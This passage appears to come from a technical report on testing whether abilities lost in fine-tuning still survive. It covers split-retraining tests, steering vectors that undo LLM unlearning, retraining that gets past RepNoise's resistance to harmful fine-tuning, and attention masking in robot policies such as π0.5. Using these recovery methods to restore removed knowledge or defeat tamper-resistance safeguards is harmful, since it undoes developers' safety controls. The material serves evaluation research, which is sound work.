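The same split can test a lost condition, although this extrapolates from experiments on facts. Suppose the base medical assistant adapted its answers to eight audiences, but after reward training it answers them all the same way. The tester retrains it on the tags "clinician", "patient", "nurse" and "child", then runs the swap test on the other four, "pharmacist", "carer", "student" and "researcher".

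These tags have meanings, unlike random birthdays, so the training tags and the held-out tags aren't independent. A control that learns from four tags to adapt its answers to the reader may infer what a pharmacist needs from the ordinary meaning of "pharmacist". Success on the held-out tags is evidence of an old pathway only to the extent that the fine-tuned assistant scores higher than the control on them, or reaches the same score with fewer examples.

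A developer who plans ahead can avoid this problem by using meaningless codes. Before the reward training, the developer flips a coin for each of 40 codes to decide whether it calls for technical or plain answers, then teaches the codes to the assistant. Afterwards, the tester retrains the assistant on 30 of them and tests it on the other 10. The 30 codes give no clue to the other 10, so an assistant that has lost the meanings of those 10 has an even chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting at least 9 right is 11/1,024, or about 1 percent.

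If the held-out codes come back, retraining can't have taught them. The real tags may have survived even if the codes don't come back, because the assistant learned the codes in a short fine-tuning run, much as Deeb and Roger's model learned the birthdays.

### Reversal by steering

In *steering*, the tester adds a fixed vector to the suppressed model's activations during a run, without changing its weights. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used it on models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned the facts about two of them. The unlearning mainly trained the models to prefer answers such as "I don't know". For Qwen2.5-7B in English, unlearning lowered the score on questions about those two authors from 93 to 3 out of 100.

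To find the vector, they went back to the model from before the unlearning and made a copy of it unlearn different authors. They compared the activations of the original and the copy on the same questions. The difference at each layer, scaled to length 1, gave a direction g that represents the effect of unlearning in general. They then subtracted this direction from the activations h of the first unlearned model, at three neighbouring layers:

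h′ = h − α‖h‖ g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength of the push. For English, α was 0.5, so the push was half as long as the activations.

Steering recovered about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 percent in Gemma2-9B. Random vectors of the same length had a much smaller effect. A vector found with English questions also restored some answers in the four other languages. Because the vector came from other authors, it is very unlikely to have contained the missing facts, so this test has the same advantage as Deeb and Roger's split.

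These recovery figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers using the forgotten questions themselves, only 40 per language. Their models had also learned the facts in fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's model had learned the birthdays. So facts learned in fine-tuning can survive unlearning. The outcome may depend on the unlearning method, since learning to say "I don't know" requires little change to what a model has stored. But Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other methods, including one that directly lowers the probability of the right answer.

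Steering is well suited to testing a lost condition because the tester can add the same vector whatever the tag, so the vector carries no information about which tag the model received. If steering widens the gap between the model's answers to clinicians and to patients, that information must have come from the prompt through the model's own layers.

In the earlier example of an assistant that gives doses only to clinicians, fine-tuning switched off one neuron. Adding 1 to that neuron's input on every prompt corrects the answers in all four cases. Because the added amount is always the same, the value of c must still come from the prompt. Donor activations, by contrast, may already contain the answer.

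The tester should also look for such a vector in the never-had-it control, using the same method and the same limit on the vector's strength, because a strong vector might make even an unused tag affect the output.

### When recovery fails, or succeeds too easily

A failed recovery means only that one procedure didn't work within its budget. Deeb and Roger tried their method on a model trained with RepNoise, a technique meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who had searched less might have concluded that the information was gone.

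The split design can fail for another reason. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts may not bring back the others, even though the model still contains them all. Likewise, if reward training blocked each audience tag separately, retraining on "nurse" might not restore the model's use of "pharmacist".

The result also depends on when the tester measures. In Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, French became much harder to restore once its representations had begun to erode. By that stage, an informative French context hardly improved the model's predictions of French text, while English context still helped with English. They saw similar results with English and Turkish, which have less structure in common, and in limited cases with code-writing models fine-tuned on particular formatting styles. If a developer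 saves checkpoints during reward training, the tester can measure savings at each one and find out when the pathway became much harder to restore.

Some recoveries succeed only because the tester has put the pathway back. If θ_F stands for the weights of the fine-tuned model and θ_B for those of the base model, a tester can move from one to the other by increasing λ from 0 to 1:

θ = θ_F + λ(θ_B − θ_F)

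At λ = 1 the result is the base model, which uses the tag. Recovery at a smaller λ doesn't show what survived in the fine-tuned model, because each step toward λ = 1 adds some of the base model's pathway. Retraining with a penalty that pulls the weights toward the base model has the same flaw. So does restoring a single saved number, as Samanta and colleagues did in their toy network. They note that this repair depends on having an earlier checkpoint.

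The base model can still supply example answers for the retraining if the control trains on the same ones. Those answers then can't explain any advantage the fine-tuned model has over the control.

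## What did these tests find in robot policies that ignore instructions?

Several research groups have run both behavioural and internal tests on the same few robot policies, so their results can be checked against each other. The policy they study most is π0.5, which joins a vision-language model called PaliGemma to a smaller network, the *action expert*. PaliGemma reads the camera images and the instruction. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over ten steps into a short sequence of arm movements. GR00T N1.7 is divided in a similar way. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, whose Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites have ten tasks each. In every Object task, the instruction is something like "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and several other groceries are in view.

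### A new request in the same scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports swap tests on π0.5, GR00T and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. The researchers kept each LIBERO-Object scene fixed and asked for each of the other five objects in turn, all of which were visible, within reach and familiar from training. They also ran a similar test on real robots.

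| Setting and policy | Went for the requested object (%) | Finished the requested task (%) | Went for the original object (%) | Finished the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
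| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The failures resemble those on LIBERO-CF and also occur in policies that learn to predict video. Yet the instruction still affects what these policies do. When the researchers replaced it with a random sentence about unrelated objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent on Object and from 98.0 to 11.7 percent on Goal, where the scene doesn't show which of the ten tasks to do.

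Replacing only the object names with random nouns did far less harm than using a random sentence. On Object, π0.5 still succeeded 96.6 percent of the time, so most of the harm from a random sentence there must come from the unfamiliar wording. The policy seems to need a sentence of the usual kind, but it uses the scene to choose which object to pick up. On Goal, success with random nouns was 81.5 percent, which probably understates how much the names matter. The researchers' list of words to replace didn't include "stove" or "wine", so some altered instructions may still have identified their task.

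### What the probes could read

The researchers also trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T to identify the requested object. The probes were almost perfectly accurate both before and after fine-tuning. This is compatible with the failed swaps, because the probes' input was the average activation of the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. A probe on the action expert's tokens would have been a better test of whether information about the requested object reached the action expert.

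*Encoded but Not in Control* also measures changes that a probe's accuracy would miss. The researchers split the instruction activations of the base and fine-tuned π0.5 into 12 shared components. For each component, they calculated how much of the variation only the scene could explain and how much only the requested object could explain. From the second layer onward, fine-tuning raised the scene's share and lowered the object's share in every component, though the object's name remained readable. The researchers don't claim that this shift caused the failures.

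They also estimated how much of the input to the action expert came from the instruction's tokens. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the share stayed between 25.6 and 27.9 percent, even though replacing the instruction with a random sentence left success at 78.6 percent on Long and only 11.7 percent on Goal. The share is therefore a poor guide to how much the policy depends on the instruction. The calculation also counts anything that image tokens have already picked up from the instruction as coming from the image.

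A third measurement converted activations from the middle of the action expert into predicted movements. Instructions that named another visible object changed these predictions more than instructions that named something absent from the scene. This is some evidence that the computation depends on which object is named. But the measurement used only one successful run per policy, and it captured the size of the change, not whether the movement shifted toward the requested object.

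### Following the scene or a remembered place

An arm can go to the wrong object because the policy associates the scene with a familiar task, or because it associates the instruction with the place where the requested object stood during training. In LIBERO-Object's training demonstrations, the requested object always stands in one of two places, and Zhang and colleagues used this to separate the two shortcuts. They chose five scenes and new requests for which the requested object, its training place and the original target were all in different positions, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

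| Policy | Original target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 200 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 200 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 200 |

The first three policies mostly follow the scene, while the π policies mostly follow the instruction but go to where the object used to be. A swap test that recorded only success would score all six about the same.

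These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5 percent of trials. The choice of objects could explain some of the difference. If a newly requested object was in the same place during training as the original target, both shortcuts lead to the original target. But at the rates in this table, nearly nine in ten of the newly requested objects would have to share that place to produce 86.5 percent. The two groups may also have used different versions of the model, and they counted attempts differently.

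In a second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the original instruction but swapped the requested object with another. The gripper of π0.5 closed first on the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The other five policies never did so in 800 episodes.

The models' attention patterns may explain the difference. The π0.5 base model kept PaliGemma's ability to attend from an object's name to the object's new position, but the π0 base model had lost it. After LIBERO fine-tuning, attention from the name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and 0.8 times the average in π0. When the instruction named a different object, the figure for π0.5 dropped to 1.3, so the attention depended on the name.

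Receiving the name would let the image tokens guide the arm, but attention from the name to the image doesn't establish that they receive it. To check this, the researchers changed only the name and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, tokens covering the named object typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as tokens covering neither the old nor the new object. In π0, they changed about half as much as those other tokens.

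### Blocking one route at a time

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert directly, when the expert's tokens attend to the instruction, or indirectly, when they attend to image tokens that have already attended to it. *Attention masking* blocks either route by setting the attention between the chosen groups of tokens to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

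Zhang and colleagues applied these masks to the scenes with exchanged objects. Their strict count of reaches leaves out two of the five tasks, because the moved object there stands in a place the arm might remember from other tasks. The completed tasks include all five, which is why they can outnumber the reaches. Each row covers 200 episodes:

| Policy and blocked route | Reached the moved object | Went to its training place | Completed the task |
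|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5, through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5, direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5, both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0, none | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0, through the image | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0, direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| π0, both | 2 | 128 | 19 |

The first three rows are the evidence described earlier that π0.5 has an overridden pathway through the image. The fourth row strengthens that evidence. Blocking the direct route led to an improvement, but nearly all of it disappeared when the image route was blocked too, so the improvement depended on the image route.

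Masking might simply disrupt the policy, so the researchers repeated the tests with the objects in their usual places. With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes. In a later run of 250 episodes, the arm reached the right object every time without a mask and 213 times with the image route blocked. Blocking the image route therefore disrupts the policy somewhat, but too little to explain a fall from 29 to 0.

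To test what the direct route carries, the researchers made the orange juice the target, then gave the action expert an instruction for a second object while giving the image tokens the original instruction. The gripper went to where the second object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action expert received the original instruction or none.

Something besides the instruction also competes with the image route. With both routes blocked, π0.5 received no information about what to pick up, but its gripper still went to the training place in 86 of 200 episodes. In these scenes, the training place is also where the original task's target was, so the scene alone can lead the arm there.

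In π0, blocking the direct route produced no correct reaches, so there is no sign that this route was overriding a working pathway. Blocking the image route kept the arm away from the training place in about 70 episodes, which suggests that the image route carries part of the shortcut. PaliGemma could link names to moved objects, so the robot training that led to π0 must have suppressed or deleted that link, but masking can't determine which.

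The results can also differ between objects within one policy. In π0.5, attention from the words "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the object itself. Masking the direct route's effect helped the arm reach the soup and the butter in the exchanged scenes, but not the BBQ sauce.

### A correction without training

If the image route is being overridden, strengthening it and weakening its rival should improve behaviour without new training. Zhang and colleagues did this at each of the action expert's ten steps. Let v be the change that the action expert would normally make to its draft movement. Let v₁ be the change it makes when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names, and v₂ the change when the action expert can't read the instruction directly. The corrected change is:

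v_new = v + a(v − v₁) − b(v − v₂)

The first bracket is the image route's contribution, and the second is the direct route's. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the first contribution and removes the second. The formula requires no information about where the object is.

On the ten Object tasks with exchanged objects, π0.5's rate of correct reaches rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and its success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. The arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers chose a and b partly on tasks that also appear in the evaluation. However, the rate of correct reaches still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 percent on episodes that shared no task or starting position with those used to choose a and b.

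The method that Fang and colleagues used with LIBERO-CF amplifies everything the instruction contributes, including the pull toward where the object was in training. Across three suites with moved objects, this method lowered π0.5's average rate of correct reaches from 62.6 to 61.1 percent, while treating the routes separately raised the rate to 76.5 percent. On the soup task, Fang and colleagues' method reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

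The same correction produced only 6 correct reaches in 500 episodes with π0, and no completed tasks. π0 is a useful control because the object names in its instructions don't pick out objects that have been moved. This result makes it less likely that the formula creates the behaviour just by pushing the arm hard enough.

### Does vision outweigh language?

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes that four of the five language-controlled policies it studied prioritize vision over language whenever the scene reveals the goal. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language. But if image tokens carry the instruction, a policy may rely on the visual route because that is how it gets the instruction.

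Results from both papers support this interpretation. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between the image and the instruction, π0.5's success on Goal fell from 96.0 to 11.5 percent, even though the action expert could still read the instruction directly. When they blocked only that direct access, success was 96.5 percent. On these tasks, π0.5 depends on the instruction, which affects its actions through attention between the instruction and the image.

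In the other paper, π0.5 succeeded on 6 percent of Goal episodes with an empty instruction. Inserting PaliGemma's activations from runs with the correct instruction raised this to 80 percent. The scene was the same with and without the inserted activations, which supplied the missing information about which task to do. That information came from the instruction, yet the researchers present the result as evidence of visual dominance.

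A fall in success after masking can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5's success rate on the Long tasks fell from 93.5 percent to 0 percent when they blocked the exchange between image and instruction, to 39.0 percent when they blocked the direct reading, and to 71.5 percent when they blocked both. The policy did better with no access to the instruction than with partial access, so some of the damage from a single mask must come from putting the policy in a state that never occurred in training. Masking is more convincing evidence when it improves a specific behaviour, as it did with the moved objects.

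OpenVLA, an older policy, failed completely on all four suites when its action tokens couldn't attend to the text. It processes the image before the instruction, and its image tokens can't attend to later text, so the instruction can't reach the action tokens through them. However, the mask also hid the fixed wording around the instruction. As a check, Shi and colleagues hid a single line-break token, which lowered the score by less than half a point, but this is a much smaller change than hiding all the text. Keeping the fixed wording and swapping only the task description would show whether OpenVLA uses the content of the instruction.

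The three groups also removed the instruction from π0.5 in different ways. With normal instructions, its success was between 86 and 99.5 percent in each case. Without them, the results were:

| Method of removal | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty instruction, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | 62.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 56.6 |
| Both routes masked, Shi and colleagues | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
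| Random sentence, *Encoded but Not in Control* | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |

All three methods show that π0.5 needs the instruction on Goal. On Object, the success rate that remains after removing the instruction ranges from 22 to 65 percent across methods. Differences between model versions may explain part of this range, but it is wide enough that a single removal method is not a reliable measure of how much a policy uses language.

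Studies disagree more sharply over what π0.5 has learned. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* argues that its movements are tied to absolute positions in the workspace. When the researchers inserted activations recorded during one task into another, π0.5's arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5. But the researchers inserted the activations near the end of π0.5's 18-layer action expert, where the movement may already be almost complete. If so, replaying it would send the arm to the old position even if the policy could have found the new one. π0.5 also gained reaches when Zhang and colleagues masked the direct route, which is hard to explain if its movements can't adapt to a moved object.

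### Tests that are still missing

None of these studies measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the lost ability. For π0, this is the test that could distinguish a suppressed link between names and objects from a deleted one. A tester would fine-tune it on a few demonstrations with objects in new positions and count how many it took before π0 reached objects in positions it hadn't been trained on. The control policy would need to start from a comparable vision-language model that had never learned which names go with which objects. The instruction-free policies from the LangForce experiments wouldn't be enough, because they started from a vision-language model that might already link names to objects. They would be a better control for testing the later step, from the instruction to the movement.

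Zhang and colleagues compared their correction with a version of π0.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow language better. The fine-tuned version reached 78.7 percent of moved objects on average, and the correction, which involved no training, reached 76.5 percent. The comparison included no learning curve or control, so it can't show whether fine-tuning restored an old pathway or created a new one.

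These tests also don't include patching between the base and fine-tuned policies. Shi and colleagues leave patching and restoring earlier representations to future work. They compared representations across training stages and found that π0.5's text representations changed more than its visual ones. But a representation can change a great deal and remain usable. Placing the base model's activations in the fine-tuned policy would test directly whether the text representations did. Patching between two instructions in one policy has worked. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Swann and colleagues in which copying π0.5's image tokens from a run with a different instruction redirected the arm.

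### Applying the findings to language models

The π policies learned LIBERO by imitating demonstrations, so these results are weak evidence about how reward training changes a model's use of a conditional input. Competing influences are also unusually easy to identify in robots, because the place where the gripper closes shows which one determined the action. The closest equivalent for a language model is a question about a well-known fact, accompanied by a document that contradicts it. The answer shows whether the model used the document or its memory.

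The masking test should also work on the medical assistant. If the audience tag comes before the question, the answer's tokens can attend to the tag directly or to question tokens that have already attended to it. A tester could block each route separately, then both together, and measure the gap between the answers to clinicians and patients each time. If blocking one route widened the gap, that route would have been weakening the correct response to the tag. If the tag comes after the question, the question's tokens can't attend to it in an ordinary language model, so only the direct route remains, as in OpenVLA.

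In π0.5, much of the competing influence passes through attention to the instruction, so there is a connection to mask. But masking the tag's connections wouldn't remove what overrides the tag in the assistant trained with a reward that ignored the tag, because that reward's push toward plain answers doesn't depend on the tag.
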